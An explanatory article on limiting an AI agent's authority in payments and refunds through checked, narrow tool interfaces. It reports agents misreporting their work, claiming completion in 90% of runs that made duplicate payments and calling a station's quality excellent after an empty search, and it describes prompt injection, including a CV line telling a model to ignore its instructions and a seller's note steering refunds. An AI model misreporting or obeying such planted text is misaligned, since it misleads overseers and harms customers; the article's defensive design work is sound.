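# Limiting a language model's authority in high-stakes web transactions with restricted tool interfaces

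## What authority does a language model have in a web transaction?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot refund an order or pay a bill, though it can write a convincing statement that it has. Companies let it act by connecting it to tools, which are functions in ordinary software that run when the model requests them, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund, or sending an email. People usually call the model and the software around it together an AI agent.

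An agent with tools can do damage, and a restricted tool interface is one way to limit that damage. The designer gives the model a small set of fixed actions as its only way to reach the systems behind them. The model gets no browser, database connection or payment key. How much this improves safety depends on what a model with tools can do in the first place, and that depends at least as much on the surrounding software as on the model.

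Agents of this kind now handle real accounts and money. GoCardless' *How we collected the UK’s first agentic account-to-account payment with Trussell* (2026) describes the payments company's own trial, in which a donor set up a monthly gift to a British network of food banks entirely in conversation with an AI agent. The agent took the bank details, set up the Direct Debit and made the payment. The amounts on offer were £5, £10, £15 and £20 a month. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* reports on a live pilot in which agents pay companies' approved invoices through their suppliers' web portals, where finance staff often had to type in the payment details by hand. Both accounts rest on the companies' own announcements, so they are good evidence that agents make such payments but poor evidence of how often something goes wrong.

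### One refund, from request to effect

Take a shop with an assistant that can refund orders, change delivery addresses and pay bills. Ana has logged in to the shop. Her order 812 cost $50, the parcel never came, and she asks the assistant to refund it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, has refunds for lost orders among its own examples of tools, and the sequence it sets out is much the same as the one in Anthropic's *How tool use works*. For Ana it runs like this:

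1. The shop's application sends the model Ana's message, the shop's own instructions and a list of tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a description and a tool schema, which sets out the tool's arguments and their permitted types: an order number, say, and an amount in dollars.
2. The model produces a tool call. This is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool (refund_order) and a value for each argument (812 and 50). No money has moved.
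3. The application reads the call and either runs it or refuses. It can check that a tool of that name exists and that the values have the right types. If somebody has written the code for it, the application can also check that order 812 belongs to Ana, that it cost $50 and that nobody has refunded it already.
4. The application runs the refund function, which contacts the payment system with the shop's own key. Now the money moves.
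5. The application sends the result back to the model as more text. The model either writes a reply to Ana or produces another tool call, and then the sequence resumes at step 2.

Anthropic says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives only the schema and the result of the refund function, not its code. Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search, in place of the customer's application, but the model still doesn't run them itself. Zhu and Cai (2026) summarize the arrangement in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes". The harness is their name for the software around the model.

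If the application runs every well-formed call a language model proposes, the model can issue a refund by proposing one. A schema that only requires the refund amount to be a number accepts both 50 and 5,000. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) explains that a type check can reject a malformed payout account number but cannot determine whether money should go to a well-formed one that belongs to an attacker.

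### Authority and permission

A language model's authority in a web transaction includes what it can bring about through other software. Miller and Shapiro distinguish authority from permission in *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control. A program's permissions cover what it may do to the objects it can reach directly, while its authority also includes the effects it may cause through other programs it may talk to. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed.

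Ana's assistant is in Bob's position. The model has no permission on the payment system because it has no key or connection to it. But if the application runs any refund call whose arguments have the right types, the model has the authority to refund every order in the shop, for any sum the payment system allows. If the application instead refuses refunds on other people's orders, refunds above the purchase price and second refunds, and 812 is Ana's only order, the model's authority over refunds is limited to one payment of $50. The model and its permissions are the same in both cases, and only the code at step 3 differs.

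Authority in this sense does not depend on purpose, so it includes effects that nobody requested or wanted. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window and perhaps save a file, but on an ordinary operating system it can do anything its user can do, so it could also search the user's email. The shop's assistant has a similar problem. While it handles a $50 refund, it can also redirect parcels and pay bills, though the refund requires neither ability.

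The same paper describes two ways to put an upper limit on authority. The first considers only the arrangement of permissions, which amounts to treating every program as hostile. This is safe but gives a very loose limit. The second also considers how some of the programs actually behave, which gives a tighter limit. For the shop, it seems sensible to rely on the checking code, which is short enough for a person to read line by line, and to assume nothing about how the model will behave.

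### Who is calling, and what they may do

Authentication and authorization are easy to confuse. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting that party access to something. When Ana types her password, the shop authenticates her. Her password establishes only that she is Ana, so the shop must separately decide whether she is authorized to receive a $50 refund for order 812.

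Their example is an airline where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone booked on his flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Both employees can prove who they are equally well, but the airline lets them do different things.

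Adding an assistant makes it easier to confuse the parties to a transaction. The shop authenticates Ana, and the payment system authenticates the shop by its key. Nobody authenticates the model, and it isn't obvious what that would achieve, because a model whose identity is certain can still produce the wrong number. A valid key at step 4 therefore shows that the shop's software made the request, but not whether anyone was entitled to the refund.

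### What makes an action high-stakes

The stakes of a transaction depend on whether it can be reversed, as well as on how much money it moves. Changing the delivery address on an order moves no money, but the shop can't recall the parcel once the courier has handed it to a stranger. Zhu and Cai grade agents partly by how hard their effects are to undo, from simulated environments that a researcher can reset to live services and shared physical settings. They also note that a short call may affect a live bank or hospital, so the consequences of a request can't be judged from how it looks.

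A transaction can also affect people outside it. Zhu and Cai distinguish those who delegate a task from those it affects, who may have delegated nothing and need a separate way to hear of it, contest it and get redress. Of the assistant's three actions, paying bills is the worst for outsiders, because a payment to the wrong company involves a recipient who never dealt with the assistant and may leave a real creditor unpaid. The $50 refund is comparatively mild because the sum is small, both parties have an account with each other, and the shop can ask for the money back. It would be serious if the assistant could refund any order for any amount.

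### Prompt injection

The model's arguments can be wrong because of a simple error or because someone has manipulated the model. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, in order to change what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only needs the model to read his CV.

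In Ana's shop, the opening might be a seller's note attached to order 812, which the assistant looks up before it refunds anything. The note could contain a claim that all refunds now require a new delivery address, along with that address.

David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. He argues that language models don't allow this separation, because instructions and data arrive as one stream, from which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can screen for suspicious text, mark the untrusted parts, or train models to give instructions priority, and some of this makes attacks harder. But he thinks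 there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem the way programmers fixed the database one. When the model can call tools, he judges the impact of an attack by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew of the underlying pattern long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) and its billing records in a directory called SYSX. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file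 gave that. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

No single part of this was broken. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but Hardy says it became wrong on the day the compiler got the licence. In his diagnosis, the compiler had some authority from the user who ran it and some from the licence, and could not specify which to use for a given file. A deputy is a program that acts with authority on behalf of others, and a confused deputy lets somebody use that authority for a purpose its owner never intended.

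Hardy disliked all the obvious patches. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files unprotected. The engineers did let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and the compiler would use its own separate capability for the statistics. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

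Ana's assistant closely matches the story. It uses the shop's power to issue refunds, at Ana's request, after reading a seller's note. If the note steers a refund to the wrong place, the payment system still pays because the shop's key is valid. One large difference is that Hardy's compiler was a fixed program, which an engineer could rewrite to keep its two authorities separate. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no such rewrite exists for them. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "stochastic deputy" for a deputy whose choices also vary from one run to the next.

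### Least privilege and complete mediation

If no one can prevent the deputy from being confused, the remaining options are to give it fewer privileges and to check each use of them. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial describes both ideas. Its principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

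Miller and Shapiro complain that the principle of least privilege can mean either least permission or least authority, and that the two are enormously different. A language model that can only emit text has no permission on the payment system. If the principle means least permission, every shop already complies, including one whose software runs any refund the model requests. The principle restricts the model only if it means least authority.

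Complete mediation is the rule that the system must check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the primary underpinning of protection. They conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the facts may have changed. Suppose the shop verifies at the start of the chat that order 812 qualifies for a refund, and then allows refund calls without checking again until the chat ends. The first call correctly refunds Ana $50, but a second pays her another $50. The shop can prevent the second refund by checking each call against the current state of the order.

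Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings that a design deserves a careful second look if it breaks one, not as absolute rules. Their caution still seems right, since an assistant with the least possible authority could do nothing for Ana.

### Why a written instruction is not an access rule

A shop could include an instruction at step 1 telling the model never to refund more than the price of an order. This would probably work most of the time, but it cannot replace a check because, as Baig and colleagues explain, the instruction is itself text in the model's input and competes with any text an attacker has managed to put there. They say that the two compete on equal footing, which is a little too strong, because developers train models to favour instructions over text that merely resembles them. But that training only changes how often the model emits a bad call, not what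 the application does with one.

Even a low failure rate produces many failures when the volume is large. To take invented numbers, if a model kept to its instructions in 9,999 out of 10,000 manipulated requests, a shop that received a million of them would still issue about 100 bad refunds. Baig and colleagues observe that a run of successful trials puts a limit on the rate of failure but cannot rule failure out. A line of code that compares the requested amount with the price of order 812 has no such rate. It can contain a bug, but the wording of a seller's note cannot change how it makes the comparison.

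This is why designers often start by assuming that the model's output may be entirely wrong or hostile. Baig and colleagues give their imagined attacker full control over which tools the model calls and with what arguments, and require the system to stay safe anyway. A better model may well fail less often, but a design that stays safe in this worst case doesn't depend on that. Mellafe Zuvic adds that the cause of a bad call makes no difference when the call is checked. The same check can refuse it whether the model was manipulated, was tampered with during training, or merely misread the order number.

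Under this assumption, the designer can count on preventing only the harms that the checks rule out. Even if every check on refunds works perfectly, an attacker with complete control of Ana's assistant can still refund order 812 when Ana would rather have had the parcel, because the shop gave the model the authority to make that refund so that it could be useful to her. David C advises that systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

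## How unpredictable are the arguments a model chooses?

Baig and colleagues design for the worst case, in which an attacker picks every argument. A shop also needs to know how often the model chooses wrong arguments when there is no attack, because a wrong value that no check covers reaches the payment system.

A wrong argument can arise in three ways. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same request may lead to different calls. The model may lack the value it needs and invent a plausible one, or something it reads may steer it toward a wrong one.

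### Variation between identical runs

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks included emailing a contact about a meeting, finding a free hour in a calendar and totalling the value of a warehouse's stock. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Yagubyan left the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, at the usual default of 1.0.

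Yagubyan uses two measures to compare pairs of runs by the same model. For tool-sequence similarity, Yagubyan counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divides that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency compares the calls that two runs made at the same step. It is the number of name-and-value pairs that appear in both calls, divided by the number of distinct pairs that appear in either. Across all pairs of runs, tool sequences averaged 0.87 and arguments 0.69. Argument consistency averaged 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 on the other tasks.

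Yagubyan concludes that models choose the procedure more reliably than they fill in its details. That seems right, but part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. One difference among three items lowers the score by a third for tool sequences and by half for arguments. Calling a different tool at some step also reduces argument consistency at that step to zero, so the 0.69 partly reflects disagreement about tools.

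The measure for arguments has a more serious limitation when money is involved, because it ignores how much each difference matters. Suppose the assistant handles Ana's refund twice, and each call has three arguments: the order number, the amount and a reason. One call gives the reason as "parcel lost" and the other as "never arrived". They share two pairs (order 812 and $50) out of four different pairs, so they score 0.5. If the reasons match but one call asks for $50 and the other for $500, the calls again share two pairs out of four and score 0.5, even though this difference costs the shop $450 and the rewording costs it nothing.

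Yagubyan nevertheless calls argument variation benign, because argument consistency hardly correlated with success (r = 0.12, p = 0.31), whereas tool sequences did predict it. Models succeeded in 90.2% of runs where their choice of tools was most consistent and in 61.2% where it was less consistent. The claim is believable for the tasks in the study, where a search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice".

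The 19 tasks don't support extending the claim to payments, because none of them moves money. A program scored each run by checking that the required tools appeared and that certain arguments and the final reply matched expected patterns. For one email, the address had to be Alice's and the body had to contain "3pm", so an error elsewhere in the body would not have lowered the score. A model that refunded the wrong amount, say $500, in all ten runs would also have perfect argument consistency. The statistical result is weaker than the word "benign" suggests. With at most 114 combinations of model and task, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value of about 0.3, close to the 0.32 that Yagubyan found for tool sequences.

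The models were also fairly old: four from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, plus Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3. Newer models still vary. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks in which a request timed out. Across 272 pairs of runs of an identical situation, the next action was the same in 82%. The consequences varied less. Li ran 868 situations twice, and in 96% of them the agent carried out some action more than once in either both runs or neither.

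Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, found that the variation depends on the conditions. They had 13 models attempt each task four times, first in a tidy simulated world and then in one with misleading messages and failing tools. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks it solved at least once exceeded the share it solved every time by 9 percentage points in the first world and by 27 in the second. Both studies compare actions or outcomes rather than individual argument values, so they can't be used to update Yagubyan's 0.69, but they make it seem unlikely that a newer model removes the problem.

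### Invented values

A model can choose a bad argument even when there is no randomness in how it picks tokens. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) found many invented values at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next token. Chethan was building an assistant that answers questions about factories. Its users would ask about "the bonding station", which the database listed only as S4. An early version of the assistant searched for BOND-1, which did not exist. The search returned nothing, and the assistant reported that the station's quality was excellent, although it was the worst on the line that week.

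Chethan then put 72 questions to one model, Qwen3-32B, twelve for each of five simulated factories and a warehouse. The model got the same questions under two conditions. When the tool schema accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented one in 31 of the 72 calls, or 43%. When the schema listed the valid identifiers, the model invented none, and all 72 calls returned correct results.

The 43% figure comes from one mid-sized model that had no list of identifiers, and Chethan warns against generalizing it. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the listed identifiers came with descriptions of what they referred to. Chethan expects the list alone would have removed most of the errors. It is unclear how many invented identifiers led to an empty result, because the paper's table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, while its text includes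 them in the 31.

The 0% is more dependable because software compares the value with the list and rejects anything else, however skilled the model is. But the model can still choose the wrong entry, such as S3 instead of S4, and a list of valid stations can't prevent that. This kind of error is more dangerous in a shop than in Chethan's factories, where an invented name usually matched nothing. Shops tend to number their orders in sequence, so if the assistant writes 821 instead of 812, that is probably somebody else's order. A list that contains only Ana's orders would exclude it.

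Models can invent the names of arguments as well as their values. Qi, Tang and colleagues renamed the arguments of familiar tools and gave the new schemas to two small models of 8 and 9 billion parameters (*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). Even when the models picked the correct tool, 24% to 28% of the calls contained an invented argument name or a wrong value. Five published methods for reducing such errors changed the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

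Qi and colleagues trace the errors to habit. They gave six models a tool's name without its schema and asked for the same call ten times. On average, between 57% and 71% of attempts used the model's most common set of argument names. Errors became more common when the real schema contradicted a strong habit, though the effect was much weaker for values than for names. Their remedy, which strengthens the model's attention to the schema when it detects such a conflict, cut invented names by up to 67%. For a shop, wrong values are a bigger concern than wrong names, because an application that checks calls against the schema will reject an argument it doesn't recognize but accept a wrong amount of the right type.

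The shop also can't rely on the model to notice its mistake afterwards. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a faulty tool call into the history of a half-finished task and observed whether the agent recovered. When the fault was an empty argument, the success rate of the larger Qwen2.5 model fell by only 0.2 percentage points, against 5.3 for the smaller one. When the fault was a wrong value, the rates fell by 13.0 and 13.6 points, so the additional size hardly helped. The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, tended to accept whatever the tools returned. GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points, so the weakness was not equally severe in every model.

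### Steering by text the model reads

Text can steer a model even when no attacker wrote it. Lia and Dipta planted messages in which someone other than the user asked for a change to the task, such as a different payment or quantity. When the message reached the agent, the agent followed the request in 46.2% of runs on average.

The server's check can refuse a $500 refund on order 812 whatever produced the figure, as Mellafe Zuvic pointed out, but the cause matters for predicting losses. Accidental errors scatter over many values, and many are harmless. An attacker who steers the model will choose the most profitable value and repeat it for as long as it works. An error rate measured without an attacker is therefore a poor guide to the losses an attacker would cause.

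### From an error rate to a number of bad refunds

Even without an attacker, low error rates add up at high volume, and each extra argument gives a call another chance to go wrong. If an assistant has a 0.1% chance of getting each of five arguments wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a call contains at least one error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A shop with 20,000 refund calls a day would see about 100 faulty ones, though in some the only error would be an odd reason for the refund.

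An error rate this low is hard to detect by testing. After 1,000 test calls without an error, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows 60 bad calls a day at this volume. Yagubyan ran each model on each task ten times, and even ten runs without an error are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Ten runs were enough to compare averages over many tasks, but not enough for a shop to approve a payment tool.

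### When the reply gets lost

A call can also do harm when all its arguments are correct, if the model makes it twice. Suppose the payment system sends Ana her $50, but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the shop. The application tells the model that the refund timed out, so the model makes another call, this time giving the reason as "lost in transit" instead of "parcel never arrived". The shop checks its records for a refund on order 812 and finds none, because the confirmation never came, so the payment system sends another $50.

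Ordinary programs have the same difficulty, since the sender can't tell a lost request from a lost reply. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier the sender attaches to a request so the server can recognize a repeat and carry out the request only once. Stripe, a payments company, returns the original result if a key is repeated with the same details, and an error if the details differ.

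Li tested models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models checked what had happened before trying again, and duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs. When the original request took effect about 90 seconds after it was sent, they checked, found nothing, tried again and produced a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. That rate was almost the same for strong and weak models because none of them saw an error to react to.

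A model cannot fully solve the problem of the slow request by being careful. Li proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the request was lost, so the agent can finish the task only by sending it again. In the other, the request is still on its way. Until it arrives, every lookup gives the same answer in both situations, so an agent that always resends a lost request will also resend a delayed one, and the action happens twice. Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request still duplicated it.

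These percentages apply to runs in which Li had caused a fault, so they are weak evidence of how often real payments fail this way. They also come mostly from actions that did not accept a key. For actions that did, the strongest models produced duplicates in only 1.5% of runs with a lost confirmation, a misleading error, a slow request or a half-finished batch. When Li changed the services so that every action that could produce a duplicate accepted a key, four models attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

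The remaining failures came from how the models handled the keys. Among retries of slow requests, none of the 432 that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced duplicates. In two more, the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, across all the services, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

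Lia and Dipta ran a similar test in which an action returned an error that did not reveal whether it had taken effect. The error barely reduced the share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 solved, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's share fell from 92.4% to 76.7%. One model encountered the same fault in two runs. In one run it first checked whether the action had taken effect, and in the other it repeated the action without checking. In about half of the runs where a model mishandled the error, the application refused the repeated action, which prevented a duplicate.

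### Requests that change after a restart

Software that runs agents often saves checkpoints so that an agent can resume from an earlier point after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can lead to a duplicate payment. An agent transfers $500 to Bob, using a random reference number it has generated so that the bank can recognize a repeated request. The agent then crashes, and the software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The bank still has a record of the payment, but the agent no longer remembers making it. It generates the request again with a new reference number, so the bank doesn't recognize the repetition, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

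In their experiment, all ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test was small, with a single model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank, and the researchers deliberately placed the checkpoint just before the payment. They also reviewed problem reports for twelve widely used agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a related failure in LangGraph, one of the twelve, where recovery at the wrong moment led to two payments under a single approval.

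Zheng and colleagues argue that the standard protections all depend on a program repeating its request exactly, which language models don't reliably do. Even at temperature 0, rounding inside the graphics processors can change the output. They propose logging every irreversible call and, after a restore, having a second model judge whether a new call means the same as an old one. They had not built this when they published, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge or that an attacker could fool it. For a refund, it seems simpler to keep the model's wording from affecting the key.

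### Who makes the key

Some designs compute the key from the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a hash function to turn the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period into a short fingerprint. Changing any of these gives an unrelated fingerprint. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected arguments only, and its software stores each key for 24 hours by default. The designer of a refund tool could select the order number and amount but leave out the reason.

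Alternatively, the shop's own software can issue the key. Before it contacts the payment system, it creates a record for this refund of order 812, gives the record a key, and attaches that key to every attempt. The model neither supplies the key nor sees it. Here is how the three designs would handle Ana's refund, if the payment system applies Stripe's rule about changed details:

| Event | Key from all arguments and the time period | Key from order number and amount | Key issued by the shop for each refund |
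|---|---|---|---|
| The model rewords the reason | Pays twice | Pays once | Pays once |
| The model changes $50 to $45 | Pays $95 in total | Pays $95 in total | Rejects the retry |
| The model retries two days later | Pays twice | Pays twice | Pays once if the key is still on record |
| Ana is due two separate refunds of $10 | May pay only one | Pays only one within 24 hours | Pays both |

The last row shows why one key per order is not enough for many shops. Ana might be due $10 for one damaged item and later $10 for another, and a key tied only to the order would block the second refund. So the shop needs a key for each refund, and something other than the model has to decide when a new refund begins. If the model could open new refund records freely, it could get a new key for every retry and issue duplicate refunds again. A limit on the total refunded for each order, including refunds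 still awaiting confirmation, is a useful second safeguard.

Li similarly recommends that the software around the model fix one key for each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. This would have prevented both of the "-retry1" cases. But if the model requests the wrong refund amount on the first attempt and no check stops it, the shop will still pay the wrong amount, though only once.

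A key is also useless if the interface lets the caller leave it out. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found this gap in ACP, a checkout protocol for agents. ACP's ordinary web interface requires a key. Its version for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes the key optional, so a request to complete a purchase without one passes the schema check. The paper proposes requiring the key and tying it to the caller, the tool, the checkout session and the contents of the request.

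Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) examines a draft internet standard for idempotency keys, under which each server sets how long it keeps them and senders should not rely on them for longer. A retry is safe only if the longest delay between two attempts fits within that period. If Ana comes back on Monday to a chat that broke off on Friday, the payment system may have deleted Friday's key, even though the shop still has it on record. The shop's software should then check with the payment system whether the first payment went through before it sends another.

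## How does a fixed set of actions limit what the model can do?

An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments, but not payments that should never have been made. A designer can prevent those without relying on the model's choices by giving it no calls that could cause them. To check whether an interface achieves this, the designer needs to know its reachable effects, which are everything that some sequence of permitted calls could cause.

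The designer can work out which states the model could reach, starting from the accounts as they stand now. The designer adds every state that one permitted call could lead to, with any arguments the server would accept, then repeats this from each new state until no more appear. The model's output can't lead outside this set, so the worst loss in the set is an upper limit on the harm. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how the model will behave, because it starts from the same worst case as Baig and colleagues and *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026).

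Tracing every path takes more work than listing known dangers, but it finds more. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) planted eight holes in a trading application. The application's existing check, which searched for forbidden strings, caught two. A check that traced which parts of the program could reach which others caught all eight. Takashita made both the holes and the better check, so the result illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

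### General tools and specific tools

Suppose Ana also has the assistant pay her household bills from an account that holds $3,000. The designer could give the model any of these tools for the job:

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the model can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Send any web request | An address and the contents | Anything another server will do for the shop's software |
| Run any database query | The query | Every record that the database login can read or change |
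| Transfer money | A payee and an amount | Up to $3,000, paid to anyone |
| Pay a bill already due | A choice of bill | The bills on the list, each paid to its registered payee |

General tools can handle many different requests, but they also tend to do more than their designers intended. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note that "find", a standard command for searching a computer's files, can also run code on the files it matches. They recommend giving an agent a tool that can only search files.

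Suppose three bills are due: $40 for the phone, $60 for water and $120 for electricity. The server will pay each one only once, in full, to the payee it has on record. Each bill ends up either paid or unpaid, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, and at most $220 can leave the account. This limit holds even if the model makes ten thousand calls, invents a fourth bill or follows an attacker's instructions, because the server rejects any bill that isn't on the list or that it has already paid.

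The number of possible outcomes is a poor measure of risk. If the tool allowed part payments up to the amount due on each of the three bills, there would be about 288 billion possible outcomes, counted to the cent, but the most the model could pay would still be $220. With the transfer tool, a single call could send $3,000 to a thief.

The limit applies only to money that leaves the account. It doesn't stop the assistant from paying nothing, which is one of the eight outcomes and would help an attacker who wants Ana's electricity cut off.

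### What the $220 limit assumes

The list must contain only genuine bills. If a fraudster adds a false $500 bill, there are 16 possible outcomes and the maximum rises to $720. The fraudster doesn't need to manipulate the model, which would pay the false bill as part of its normal work. Genuine bills that arrive later also raise the maximum, so $220 is the limit only for today's list.

Each bill must also be payable only once. If a retry could pay the electricity bill again, 25 payments of $120 would empty the account.

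The model must also have no other way to move or redirect the money. Suppose the designer adds a tool for updating a payee's bank details. The tool moves no money itself, but a model that calls it before paying the bills can send all $220 to an attacker's account. This is why the definition of reachable effects refers to sequences of calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar combination, in which an agent that can only search for files and move them could find sensitive ones and put them on a public drive.

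A single general-purpose tool can let a model get around the limits of all its other tools. Takashita sorted what one coding agent could do into ten kinds of effect and, for each kind, removed every tool named for it. The agent could still produce five of the ten through the shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer. The same problem applies to other agents with general-purpose tools. If Ana's assistant had a browser logged in to her bank, the assistant could use it to get around the limits of the bill-paying tool.

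### Ways to narrow an interface

The simplest way to narrow a tool is to remove an argument. A transfer tool needs a payee and an amount from the model. Both are authority fields, meaning arguments that decide whom or what an action affects. The bill-paying tool needs neither, because the server looks them up in its own records, and an attacker can't make the model change a value that the model doesn't supply. The designer can also remove the account number and have the server take it from Ana's login. Removing arguments makes a tool less flexible, however. A refund tool that takes only an order number always refunds the whole order, so a shop needs another tool to refund one damaged item.

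If an argument can't be removed, the designer can often replace free text with a list of choices. Chethan's factory assistant stopped inventing station names once the schema listed the valid ones. A list also limits how much information an argument can carry. A choice among four refund reasons conveys at most two bits, whereas a free-text reason could contain Ana's home address or instructions aimed at the next model that reads the record.

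Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to the output of a model that has read untrusted text. In their example, an assistant has to find this month's invoices among many files and email the information to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can cause a wrong report about itself, but it can't pass an instruction to the model that sends the email.

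Lists work well when the options are known in advance. For items that come up during a conversation, the server can issue opaque references, which are random labels that mean nothing outside its records. When the assistant looks up Ana's bills, the server returns a label for each, and the payment tool accepts only labels the server issued to her. A label the model makes up will almost certainly match nothing, whereas a made-up order number might match a real order. These references work much like the capabilities Hardy wanted for his compiler.

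It matters when the server issues the model's permissions. In the design for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), trusted software fixes what the agent may do before the agent reads any file or tool output. After that, the software can only narrow the agent's authority. Injected text may still influence which call the model proposes, but it can't add to the calls that will work.

A reference can also hide a value from the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a two-model design first proposed by the programmer Simon Willison. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and stores its answer in a variable. The planning model can pass this variable to a tool without seeing its contents, and ordinary software fills in the value when the tool runs. This protects the planning model from hidden instructions,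 but it doesn't make the value correct. If the variable holds a bank account number copied from a seller's note, the money still goes to whoever wrote the note, so for payments a reference should stand for a record the shop made itself.

The designer can also separate reading from acting. *If Agents Were Angels* describes how an agent can leak a secret without breaking any rule, by reading it with permission and then sending it to an outsider in an ordinary message. The danger comes from one agent having private data, untrusted text and a way to send things out, so an agent that reads sellers' notes is safer if it can't also issue refunds. Granting permissions in stages also helps. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a user who wants to find duplicate records, see them, and delete one. Their system first grants permission to read and summarize.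 It grants permission to delete only after the user has picked a record, and only for that record.

Fixing the order of steps in advance further limits what the model can do. In the plan-then-execute pattern, also from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model commits to a list of calls before it reads any outside data. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can corrupt the text of that email but can't add a second email or delete the inbox. But if the plan leaves the recipient open until later, the hidden instruction can influence that too. The pattern also works poorly when the right action depends on what the model finds. For example, Ana's assistant has to look up order 812 before it can determine whether a refund is due.

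### The action-selector pattern

The strictest of these designs is the action-selector pattern. The model reads the user's request, picks one or more actions from a fixed list, and gets no results back. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this pattern to a switch statement in an ordinary program. In their customer-service example, the model can only fetch a link to the customer's last order, direct her to the page for changing her password, or direct her to the page for changing her payment details. An action can also be a template with blanks for the model to fill in, such as a prepared database query.

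In Ana's shop, the model would read only her message and choose "refund a lost parcel". The shop's software would find the order, check it, pay the refund and display the result. The seller's note on order 812 would never reach the model, so nothing in the note could change the model's choice.

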